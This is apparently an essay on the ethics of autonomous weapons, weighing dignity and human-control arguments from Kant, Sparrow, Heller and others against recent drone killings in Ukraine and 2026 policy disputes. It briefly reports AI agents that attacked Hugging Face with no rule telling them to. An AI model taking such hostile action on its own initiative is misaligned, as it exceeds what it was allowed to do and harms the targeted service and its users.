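Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn (2013), in *The Morality of Autonomous Robots*, compare a robot that kills to an elaborate mousetrap. They argue that people may set traps for mice but owe human beings more dignity. A soldier can care about human dignity and military honour, whereas a robot treats a person as an object.

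The comparison to a trap fits a landmine better than a weapon that does not fire on a man who surrenders. Johnson and Axinn could answer that a more selective trap is still a trap because it cares about nothing. But their objection would then no longer apply to a machine that cared about the people it might kill. They also need to explain why it is not enough for the person who sets the trap to care.

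Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), calls killing by autonomous weapons "death by algorithm". He would forbid fully autonomous weapons even if they selected targets properly and saved many lives. He accepts weapons under "meaningful human control", which a commander might exercise by choosing an area without civilians.

One of Heyns's reasons is that whoever programs or launches a fully autonomous weapon decides in advance, on the basis of imagined cases, that people who fit a description will die. He compares this to a mandatory death penalty, under which a judge must sentence everyone convicted of a certain crime to death. Many lawyers think such laws violate the right to life because a judge ought to consider each defendant individually.

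But a court punishes someone for what he has done, so it must examine his case. Soldiers do not kill enemies as a punishment, and Heyns accepts that commanders may target whole categories of people. An officer who orders his guns to shell a trench at dawn has also decided in advance that whoever is there may die.

Heyns also argues that the weapon reduces its target to the zeros and ones of computer code, so that one death is indistinguishable from another. Any computer represents people this way, however sophisticated it is. It is less clear that doing so is disrespectful, because what matters is how someone uses the information. A hospital monitor also turns a patient into a row of numbers, and nurses use those numbers to keep him alive.

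Heyns's third reason is the loss of hope. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler caught up with a damaged American bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns admits that targets in modern war often have no real chance of such mercy, but he thinks a world where machines are allowed to kill people would be bleaker for everyone. This is a reason to regret the weapons, although on Walzer's view of mercy the bomber's crew had no right to be spared.

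Heyns says that machines "by their very nature" can never understand the importance of a life. He gives little argument for this beyond their lack of morality and mortality. If a machine could consider an individual on the spot and let him go, the objections about advance decisions and mercy would be much weaker.

### What you could say to an enemy

In *War and Massacre* (1972), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to explain why some acts of war are wrong whatever they achieve. He argued that hostility must be aimed at its target as a person and must respond to something about him. For example, someone who thinks a taxi driver has overcharged him may argue about the fare, but may not mock the driver's accent or let down his tyres.

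Nagel suggested imagining what an attacker could say to his victim. A soldier with a bayonet could say, "It's either you or me." Nobody could offer the people of Hiroshima a similar justification, because the Americans burned them to pressure the Japanese government. Nagel thought the same principle ruled out weapons designed to maim or disfigure, since they attack the man and not just the soldier.

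Sparrow builds on this in *Robots and Respect*, arguing that applying the rule of discrimination means relating to the enemy as a person. A soldier who asks whether someone is a civilian is, he thinks, asking whether that person has a right not to be attacked. If a robot makes the decision, there is no such relationship, and in a sense nobody has decided whether the target should live.

Sparrow then raises a serious objection to his own argument. The robot may be only a tool with which a commander kills, in which case the relationship that matters is between the commander and the enemy. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away does not know who is inside. When a soldier buries a mine, the person it will kill has not yet been determined. If these soldiers can respect their victims, so can a commander who launches a robot. He could tell the man it kills, "You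 were advancing on our positions and we had to stop you."

Sparrow therefore relies on a different argument, about what sending a robot to kill someone expresses. Respect depends partly on shared conventions. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no pain, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for him. Sparrow cites a survey in which the public was very hostile to letting robots kill. He concludes that people regard killing by robot as an insult to the victim's humanity, and that this gives states enough reason to ban it.

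He admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than many critics would like. The comparison with mutilating corpses is also imperfect, because mutilation usually has no military purpose, so contempt is the obvious explanation. A commander, however, may choose a robot for its accuracy. People may also dislike the robots partly because they expect them to shoot the wrong people. If so, their hostility could fade as the machines improved.

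Sparrow's argument from personal relationships would no longer hold if robots became moral agents that could recognise people as persons. His other argument, from convention, could still hold then, but it would fail if the public stopped seeing death by robot as an insult, even if the robots understood nothing.

### Reasons that combatants owe one another

Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, wants an objection that no technical progress could remove. He thinks that Sparrow's account, and a similar one by the philosopher Peter Asaro, support a ban only until machines can appreciate the value of a person. Both look only at how the attacker regards the target. Brand draws on the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard to argue that respect must go both ways:

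1. The rules of *jus in bello* rest on the duty to treat people as ends in themselves.
2. This duty binds everyone, whatever their role. A civilian can demand that a soldier not target her, but she must accept that he could demand the same if they changed places.
3. Two parties can change places in this way only if they are beings of the same kind.
4. Machines will never be the same kind of being as humans, most importantly because they are not concerned with death as humans are.
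5. Therefore humans and autonomous weapons cannot share the duties of *jus in bello*.

The third step is the weakest. Kant thought the moral law was valid for God and angels, who do not die. A soldier who no longer cares whether he lives still has a duty to a civilian not to shoot her, and she can still demand this of him. A soldier can also wrong a newborn child, who cannot demand anything or give reasons. Korsgaard herself argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that people have duties to animals, although animals cannot have duties in return.

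Changing places seems to require only that each party could understand the duty and act on it. A machine might one day be able to do this, and Brand's objection would then no longer apply either. If a machine never can, a defender of the weapon can say that the machine, like a rifle, was never a party to the duty. The commander and the civilian are both human, and each could make the same demand of the other.

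### Deaths that nobody would call dignified

Scharre finds the dignity objection strange from a soldier's point of view. In *Army of None* (2018), he points out that soldiers burn to death, drown in sinking ships and bleed from shrapnel wounds, and that no tradition gives them a right to die with dignity. The philosopher Deane-Peter Baker doubts that being killed by a machine is less dignified than many deaths people already accept in war.

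This reply works well against anyone who thinks that human soldiers give their enemies a good death, but less well against Kant, who uses "dignity" to mean a person's worth rather than their composure. The man Orwell saw running along a trench and holding up his trousers looked undignified, but nobody had violated his dignity in Kant's sense.

A Kantian can answer that respect depends on the killer's reasons rather than on how the victim dies. Suppose a sniper shoots one man because the man is about to throw a grenade, and another to test a new sight. Both die instantly from the same kind of wound. The sniper has treated only the second man as a thing, though neither man may ever know the difference.

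This answer explains how an enemy's dignity can survive a horrible death, but it also directs attention to the person who launches the weapon. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. It was probably the first attack of its kind. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the area selected for attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

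If a commander plans to kill everything in a field, the plan makes no exception for people who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A Kantian should condemn that plan equally whether the commander uses autonomous weapons or artillery. A commander who sends a weapon that will hold its fire when it detects raised hands has a different plan. So if respect depends on the reasons of those who kill, some uses of autonomous weapons are disrespectful and others may not be.

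Critics who reject this conclusion have to account for shells and mines, which cannot recognise the people they kill. They could condemn mines as well, and Sparrow concedes that the comparison may make people more uneasy about mines rather than less uneasy about robots. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites the ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent, but attributes that ban to the mines' indiscriminate effects, not to disrespect for their victims.

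Artillery shells are a harder case for the critic, since few people want to ban them. Brand discusses Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves's objection that his view would also prohibit cruise missiles and long-range guns, forcing armies to fight at close quarters and making war much deadlier. He answers that long-range artillery is not the main reason wars have become less deadly, and credits smaller battles and better medical care. He adds that states could ban autonomous weapons even if other weapons also break the moral law. He does not identify, in either answer, anything that an autonomous weapon does to its victim that a shell does not.

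One possible difference is that a shell kills whoever is near, whereas an autonomous weapon classifies a man as an enemy and attacks him for that reason. A person might find it more insulting to be judged by a machine than to be hit by something that cannot judge. But the same classification allows the weapon to spare a medic standing next to him. A critic who objects to it must therefore prefer, at least in this respect, a weapon that would kill them both.

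### A victim's preference

The people in danger may care more about surviving than about whether a human or a machine recognises them. Suppose an army has to clear a village where 1,000 civilians live. Soldiers would kill six of them by mistake, and autonomous weapons would kill two. If everyone faces the same risk, choosing the machines cuts each villager's chance of death from 0.6 to 0.2 per cent. All the villagers could agree to this before the attack. One of Kant's tests for whether someone is using people merely as a means is whether those people could agree to how they are treated.

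Sparrow considers the historian Brian Williams's argument that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's much more destructive operations. Sparrow replies that people who must choose between two threats to their lives have not freely consented to either. He is right that their preference does not justify attacking the area. But if an attack is going to happen and is otherwise justified, their preference is a good reason to use the method they fear less.

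A Kantian might also say that dignity has no price, so nobody may trade it for safety. Kant thought people have duties to themselves, and he even denied that a person may sell a tooth. If killing by machine did violate dignity, the villagers' agreement would not make it right. But without strong independent evidence of the violation, it would be odd to use their dignity as a reason for exposing them to three times the risk.

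Brand says that even a 10 per cent reduction in casualties would make his position hard to choose. He replies that military strategy causes more unlawful deaths than soldiers who disobey orders do, causing most of them, so armies could save many lives by changing their strategy. That may be true, but a commander could change strategy and also use the more accurate weapon.

Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so they might have different preferences from the villagers. An accurate machine may be worse for them than a frightened recruit who misses, unless the machine is also better at accepting surrender.

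### Soldiers as tools of the state

Kant's writing on war supports a surprising argument for replacing soldiers with machines. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he complained that hiring men to kill or be killed uses them as machines and tools. On that view, the state could use real machines instead. Remotely piloted weapons would only partly solve the problem, because the state would still be hiring people to kill. Autonomous weapons would come closer to ending the hiring of people either to kill or to be killed.

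The argument is persuasive about what a state owes its own soldiers, but it doesn't cover what the state may do to the enemy. A government could stop using its own soldiers as tools and still treat foreigners as vermin. Kant also had another remedy, which was to give soldiers a say as citizens. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he denies that a ruler may send his subjects to war as a farmer uses up his potatoes and chickens. Citizens must consent, through their representatives, to each war.

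This remedy relies partly on the burdens of war. Kant expected citizens to hesitate before voting for war because they would have to fight in it, pay for it and repair the damage. A ruler who didn't have to give up his banquets or hunts could start a war for trivial reasons. An army of machines would relieve citizens of the fighting and leave them mainly with the financial cost.

Kant also wanted standing armies to disappear because they threaten other states, which then arm themselves. Maintaining armies through a long peace eventually becomes so expensive that governments attack to end the expense. He thought hoarded treasure could have a similar effect, so his worry did not depend on the army being made up of men. A large stock of autonomous weapons would therefore be a standing army. Kant's complaint is a good reason to spare soldiers, but his wider theory of peace counts against replacing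 them with a permanent force of machines.

Kant's list of forbidden methods also mainly concerns their effect on the people who use them. He says a state must not use its subjects as assassins or poisoners, and suggests that this includes snipers who lie in wait for individuals, because such work would make them unfit to be citizens. Using autonomous weapons might have this effect on their operators, but the concern does not apply to the machines themselves.

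Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, imagines two states that agree to settle a dispute by sending only machines to fight in an area with no civilians. Both accept the result, as they would a duel between champions, and nobody dies. Madock argues that theories which condemn autonomous weapons for lacking respect would have to condemn this war too, which he finds absurd. He does not recommend using the weapons, and thinks critics should look harder for what is wrong with them.

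The objection from respect can survive Madock's example, because it concerns the people whom machines kill, and in this war they kill nobody. Sparrow could approve of the contest and still object as soon as one machine aimed at a person. Kant would object for a different reason, because he held that victory in war does not settle who is in the right, and replacing the soldiers with machines would not change that. But the example does show that the machines are not disrespectful in themselves, since there must be someone for them to disrespect.

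### The Red Cross position

The ICRC's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) on 3 December. The post's title comes close to premise 1, and it calls for governments to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which target people. Two weeks earlier, the ICRC had expressed regret at the outcome of the review conference in Geneva.

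The ICRC had already used similar moral language that summer. An ICRC advocacy paper from August lists "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines" as an ethical dilemma, alongside humanitarian and legal concerns. The same month, an ICRC expert said that anti-personnel weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Heyns makes a similar point about zeros and ones.

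The ICRC defends its proposed treaty wording on other grounds. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as those whose target profile represents people. It gives three reasons:

- The weapons would probably attack civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.
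- Police forces might use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.
- Armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

Dignity is not among these reasons. The ICRC's longer legal paper leaves ethical concerns outside its scope but says that states must deal with them too.

The risk of mistakes also explains the proposed rules better than the idea of respect does. The ICRC would still allow autonomous weapons to attack objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A missile that identifies a warship by its outline may kill two hundred sailors without recognising any of them as a person. If an infantryman were wronged by being killed in this way, the sailors would be wronged too.

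The risk of error explains the difference better. A warship will almost certainly still be a warship when the missile arrives, but a soldier may have surrendered by then. The ICRC makes the same point about a civilian bus that has carried troops and may have gone back to carrying passengers before the strike. If sensors became good enough to detect such changes up to the last second, this reason for the ban would weaken, but the worries about police forces and armed groups would remain.

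## Whether the decision to kill is really handed to the machine

Premise 4 of the four-premise argument is that using an autonomous weapon hands the decision to kill to a machine. The Red Cross makes a similar claim with the phrase "effectively delegating". But an officer can delegate a decision only to someone who can make it. He can delegate it to a sergeant, who may think it over and choose differently from him, but not to a landmine, which cannot decide anything. If a lorry driver dies on the mine, the soldiers who laid it killed him.

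### Agent or tool

Critics of autonomous weapons therefore face a dilemma. If the weapon is a tool like the mine, the person who launched it made the only decision. Premise 4 is then false, and premise 1 is met because a moral agent decided to kill. If the weapon is instead an agent that weighs reasons and could have held back, premise 4 is true. But the machine then has much of what it is supposed to lack under premise 3, which weakens the case for excluding it.

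A critic could argue that a machine can choose whom to kill without being a moral agent, just as a dog can choose whom to bite. When a policeman releases a dog into a crowd, people say he set the dog on the crowd, and they blame him for leaving the choice of victim to an animal. But few people object when he sends a well-trained dog after a fleeing robber. Leaving a choice to something that is not a moral agent is therefore not always wrong, even when the choice is about whom to hurt.

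The critic can also say that nobody makes the decision, because the human has stopped making it and the machine cannot. This avoids the dilemma but requires a stronger premise. Under premise 1, only a moral agent may decide to kill, and nobody breaks that rule if nobody decides. The critic would have to claim that every killing in war requires a moral agent's decision about the person killed. It would then also be wrong for a gunner to shell a trench without seeing who is in it.

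### Heller's case that the weapon decides nothing

In his 2023 article, Heller argues that the weapon is a tool that only applies the targeting rules people gave it, and that critics who credit it with a decision are imagining it as a human being. He quotes a simple rule under which the weapon aims and fires if the camera image matches a picture in the database with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise keeps searching. Nobody can predict every target such a rule will pick out, but whoever chose the rule decided to kill the people who fit it. Heller also quotes Deane-Peter Baker's point that if the weapon has made no decision, it is nonsense to say the operator ceded one to it.

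Even setting the figure at 95 per cent is a decision about lives. Suppose that at this setting a weapon would attack 90 of the 100 enemy soldiers in a village and 4 civilians, and that at 99 per cent it would attack 60 soldiers and 1 civilian. An officer who picks the lower setting accepts three more civilian deaths to kill thirty more soldiers, and he cannot say that the machine chose this. But he has decided only on the numbers, without considering any of the four civilians individually.

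In 2018 the ICRC objected to decisions of this general kind. In an ordinary attack, it argued, a commander intends to hit a specific armoured vehicle at the corner of a specific street, now. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon knows only the type of target, the area and the period, so his intention does not extend to each attack. Heller answers that armies have long used weapons and tactics with the same feature, without ethical objection:

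- The Mark 46 torpedo dates from the early 1960s. A helicopter crew fires it after a sonar contact, and it seeks out any submarine within range.
- The Captor mine attacked any Soviet submarine whose sound it detected.
- In reconnaissance by fire, soldiers shoot at a place where the enemy may be hiding, so that he gives himself away by moving or shooting back.
- In distributed fire, soldiers spread their shots across an area because they do not know where in it the enemy is.

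These examples are good evidence that an attacker does not need to have a particular victim in mind, unless much of modern warfare is wrong. They are less helpful for judging a weapon that searches a town, because almost anything the torpedo finds near a sonar contact will be a submarine, and soldiers who fire into a hedge are still watching it and can stop if a farmer runs out. Long use does not prove that a practice is acceptable either, since armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them.

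Heller's description fits a weapon with a fixed list of target types, even if the weapon learned from examples how to recognise them. But it does not fit the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because nobody had given them a rule telling them to attack it. If an army gave weapons to agents like these, premise 4 would become more plausible, and it would be harder for Heller to say that the machine was only carrying out its operators' intentions.

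### A role that nobody fills

Schwarz and Renic answered Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They agree that machines do not decide as human beings do, and say that critics never needed to claim otherwise. They object that a machine now fills the role a human being used to have at the moment of killing. Similarly, a hospital might replace a nurse who gives a patient a drug every hour with an automatic pump. The pump makes no medical judgements, but it also would not notice, as the nurse would, if the patient stopped breathing.

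Schwarz and Renic also reject the comparison with older weapons. The Mark 46 and the Captor looked for a narrow class of target, whereas the weapons that worry critics will use much broader criteria and act more independently. They say that a soldier who fires into a hedge may not know who is behind it, but he understands what it means to kill a human being.

This reply avoids the dilemma because it applies even if the weapon is only a tool. But removing a human role is not always wrong. The pump may give the right dose more reliably than a tired nurse, and the hospital could use it and still have somebody check on the patient. Schwarz and Renic need to say what a soldier contributes at the moment of killing that nothing else could.

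Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, asks them how a human choice at every killing would keep war from becoming barbaric, and he thinks they simply assume that war between humans is more humane. He would let an army use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state that wants to use it shows that the weapon would comply with the laws of war there at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks weapons may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a crowded city. If they cannot meet it, he says, he will happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

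Schwarz and Renic have a better case against some of Heller's evidence. His figure of nearly 95 per cent for a gun-detection system came from a company's promotional video, and the system was meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Heller accepts that people should be sceptical of such claims. This objection weakens his forecasts more than his standard, because a weapon that performed badly would fail that standard.

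Heller is right that Schwarz and Renic do not explain why a human must make each decision. But he looks for the explanation only in civilian deaths and unnecessary suffering, so he cannot be persuaded by the idea that the victim is owed a human decision whatever the results. The arguments from respect were meant to defend that idea, but they do not easily show why a shell does not wrong its victim in the same way.

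### How specific the decision must be

A person can make a narrow decision to kill or a very broad one.

| What the person chooses | Example | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This man | A sniper shoots a sentry he can see | Almost nothing |
| This group | A pilot bombs a platoon crossing a bridge | Which of the soldiers die |
| This type of target, within an hour | A crew launches a drone to destroy rocket launchers in a valley | Which launchers it hits, and who is near them |
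| Anything in an area, for a week | An officer sends machines to attack whatever moves in a wood | Who or what will be there |

Leveringhaus thinks it matters little which member of a group the weapon attacks. When a mortar shell kills one enemy soldier and not another, often the only explanation is that he was in the wrong place at the wrong time. The same explanation can be given when a machine attacks one of three soldiers. He argues that if the mortar crew did not violate the dead man's dignity, the machine's choice did not violate its target's dignity either.

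It matters much more whether the person who orders the attack knows who will be there. Suppose that each hour there is an independent 1 per cent chance of something that would make the officer call off his attack on the wood, such as refugees taking shelter in it. The chance that this happens at least once in a week is more than 80 per cent. If refugees do shelter there, the officer will have made no judgement, right or wrong, about whether the attack justified their deaths.

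Kant's account of maxims allows the decision to kill to be fairly general, because a maxim does not have to name a victim. "I will destroy the launchers in this valley within the hour, because they are shelling our town" gives a reason that applies to every launcher, but "I will destroy whatever enters this wood during the week, because the enemy may use it" gives no reason for killing refugees who enter the wood. Walzer's double intention leads to a similar result, because an officer who has arranged not to find out whether civilians are present is hardly trying to reduce harm to them.

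On either account, then, a human decision is specific enough if the reason for the attack applies to everyone the attacker aims to kill and he has good grounds for his beliefs about who else is in danger. Some autonomous weapons would meet this standard, but some tactics used by human soldiers would fail it. In the American free-fire zones in Vietnam, for example, soldiers could treat almost anyone who remained as an enemy.

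### The power to refrain

Leveringhaus's own objection is that a person at the trigger can still refuse to carry out an order, which is what he means here by human agency. Once an autonomous weapon with no operator has picked its target, it will attack, and nobody can revise the decision. This clarifies premise 4. The commander has already decided to kill, so he does not hand that decision to the machine, but he gives up the last chance for somebody to decide against it.

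Leveringhaus considers the objection that modern weapons long ago removed most of the opportunity to decide against killing. In the Kosovo war, NATO pilots flew at 15,000 feet and bombed coordinates that someone else had supplied. He answers that each pilot still had to decide whether to push the button. That is true, but a pilot who sees only coordinates has little reason to change his mind. The opportunity to do so matters more to the people below if he can learn something about them before he releases the bomb.

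Other weapons can remove this opportunity too, and autonomous weapons don't have to. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, whereas some cruise missiles accept new orders in flight. An autonomous drone could circle over a target until an operator approved the attack. If the enemy jammed its radio, a drone that required approval would break off, but one designed to attack unless an operator cancelled would go ahead and kill. Armies have a strong reason to want the more dangerous design, because jamming is one of the main reasons for making drones autonomous.

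Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, develop Leveringhaus's idea into a legal argument. They assume that autonomous weapons would obey the law at least as well as soldiers do. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy soldiers but never require them, so Orwell was free to spare the man holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that machines would attack every lawful target with all the force the law allows. They value a soldier's freedom to hold back, even if he uses it on a whim, because it lets both him and his target believe the outcome is still open. They regard that belief as part of human dignity.

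The fear of unlimited attacks is reasonable, but a commander could program a weapon to attack fewer targets than the law allows, such as no more than three vehicles, or only those moving towards his own troops. It is harder to see why whims deserve protection, since a soldier's mood can also lead him to shoot a man he would otherwise have spared. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument. They also admit that a weapon imitating human restraint would weaken it, although they see few signs that states plan to build one.

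### Refusing an unlawful order

Orwell declined to use lawful force, but a soldier's power to refuse matters more when the order is unlawful, because the victims then have a right to his refusal. In October 1956 Israeli border police were ordered to shoot anyone outdoors after a curfew began in several Arab villages. Many villagers were working in the fields and had not heard about the curfew. Officers in other villages held back, but at Kafr Qasim the police obeyed and killed nearly fifty people. An Israeli court later ruled that soldiers must disobey an order so plainly illegal that a "black flag" flies over it. If machines had enforced the curfew with that order as their targeting rule, they would have killed people in every village.

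Kant supports the duty to refuse orders, but with limits. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) he says that an officer on duty must not argue about whether an order is useful, although he may publish his criticism as a scholar. But in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* he says that people must not obey a command to do something evil in itself. Walzer also holds soldiers responsible for killing prisoners, even under orders. Both views require that the people who carry out an order can recognise what they are being ordered to do, but neither requires a person to be present at every shot.

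Autonomous weapons reduce the number of people who have to cooperate in an attack. Suppose an unlawful attack needs ten people, any one of whom could stop it, and each has a one in five chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten go along is about 11 per cent. If machines reduce the number to two, the chance rises to 64 per cent. Soldiers influence one another, so the real difference might be smaller, but losing people who could refuse is a serious reason for concern even if the machine decides nothing.

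Engineers could program the weapon to refuse some attacks, such as those on people who are not visibly armed. At least one of the AI agents that METR studied declined to join an attack that it judged malicious. But such safeguards would protect civilians only if a commander could not have the software changed before giving an unlawful order.

### Eighty approvals an hour

A person can also formally make the decision but exercise little judgment in doing so. Schwarz and Renic cite a 2024 Bloomberg article on Project Maven, an American military program that uses AI to find possible targets in large amounts of data. An operator could approve "as many as 80 targets in an hour of work", or one every 45 seconds.

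An operator who looks at the images and concludes that a building is an arms store exercises judgement in Kant's sense. If he clicks "Accept" because the software is usually right, he has judged that the software is reliable, but he has not judged what the building is. In *What Is Enlightenment?* Kant mocked people who let a book understand things for them and a doctor choose their diet so that they need not think for themselves. He would probably have said something similar about this operator.

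Walzer's idea of due care depends less on how much time the operator has than on what he does with it. Frank Richards probably took less than 45 seconds to shout into a French cellar, but shouting was the one way he might find out whether a family was inside. An operator may need no longer than that if analysts have watched a building for days and he only has to check that nothing has changed. If he is the first person to examine the building, he can hardly find out in that time who lives there, and he has not taken due care by approving the strike.

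An army could test whether these approvals protect anyone by hiding five known mistakes among every hundred proposed targets in an exercise and counting how many the operators reject. At 80 an hour, an operator would review 640 targets in an eight-hour shift. If 5 per cent were mistakes and he caught none, he would approve 32 wrongful attacks.

Heller points out that people also make the opposite mistake of disregarding accurate recommendations. He concludes that armies should keep humans in the loop if they cannot trust the machine and remove them from it if they can. That is too simple, because a system can be reliable in general and still be wrong about a particular house, and an operator who makes different mistakes from the machine may catch some of its errors.

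Shany and Shereshevsky see an important difference, at least for dignity, between autonomous weapons and software that only recommends targets. The software's operator can still reject a target. But an officer who studies a stretch of sea for a day before releasing an autonomous torpedo may exercise more judgement about who will die than an operator who approves eighty recommended strikes an hour.

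### Autonomous killings in Ukraine

The best-documented killing by an autonomous weapon is the Russian drone attack that killed three civilians at a filling station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage made this finding, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone carried a small Nvidia computer, which is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that forensic analysis showed no link to a human operator, and that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

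Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But they had also chosen the filling station, so their decision was close to a gunner's decision to shell a fuel depot.

The test near Bakhmut, in which a swarm of drones reportedly killed at least two Russian soldiers, left much more to the machines, but the evidence for it is weaker. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the company that made the drones, and ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents it as the manufacturer's claim. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), the drones flew to the front line and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to attack any target in a set area. The conclusion that they killed the soldiers rests on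 piloted drones later finding "a couple" of dead soldiers. InternetUA describes the test as a one-off and quotes a Ukrainian commander who says that people always make the key decisions in the systems his pilots use.

Evidence of autonomous attacks may often be this limited, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot send back pictures of what it attacked, and it usually destroys itself. Heller noted in 2023 that Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher drones could attack without human intervention, but that it was unclear whether either army had used them that way.

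### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American requirement of "appropriate" human judgement does not stop a machine from selecting the victim, so in practice the policy rejects premise 4.

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, argued publicly over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. He said the company had offered to help improve their reliability. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want AI weapons that operated without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate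 its operational decisions. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Amodei's main objection would no longer apply if the systems became reliable enough. Parnell's assurance about "human involvement" doesn't settle whether the machine makes the decision to kill, since the person who launches an autonomous weapon is also involved. Neither man said that only a moral agent may decide to kill.

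### The Geneva conference

The UN weapons conference in Geneva in November 2026 also left open how much human control a weapon needs. States gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026.

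The accord's drafters will have to define human control. Shany and Shereshevsky explain that almost any weapon would satisfy a broad definition, which could count the weapon's design or the decision to deploy it. They prefer a narrower definition that requires a person to be able to intervene while the weapon is engaging a target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the government experts' latest report covers control both before and during deployment, but that once the enemy jams a drone, only what people did before the launch still counts. If the accord accepts control at either stage, an army could launch a drone that keeps searching for targets after it loses contact, but if it requires control at both, the drone would have to break off.
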